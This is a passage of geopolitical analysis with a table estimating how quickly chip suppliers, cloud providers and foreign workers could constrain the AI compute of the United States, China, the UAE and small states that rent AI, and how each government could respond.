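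A Gulf state such as the United Arab Emirates has more money and its own data centers, but it needs American permission to buy advanced chips for them. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42. Nearly nine in ten of the country's residents are foreigners, so foreign technicians could in theory stop a data center within days. But the state bans unions and strikes, and can deport people who organize them.

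The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the workers or companies actually refuse. At present, when they refuse, it is usually because a government has told them to.

| Government | Who abroad could constrain it | Through whom | How soon | How it could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TSMC, South Korean memory makers, ASML | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all rely on American protection | new chips run short in three to six months, while existing data centers decline over years | press its allies, use stockpiles, build more fabs at home |
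| China | ASML, Tokyo Electron and their parts suppliers | the Dutch and Japanese governments, usually under American pressure | advanced fabs might falter within months or about 18 months, existing data centers much later | hire the service engineers, copy parts, build its own machines |
| United Arab Emirates | Nvidia and American cloud companies, and foreign technicians | mainly the US government, through export licences | new chips stop within months, American-run services within hours, and a strike takes effect within days | buy Chinese chips, deport strikers and recruit others |
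| A small state that rents its AI | the AI company or its cloud provider | the company's managers, its staff or its home government | minutes to days | change supplier or run a free model within days or weeks |
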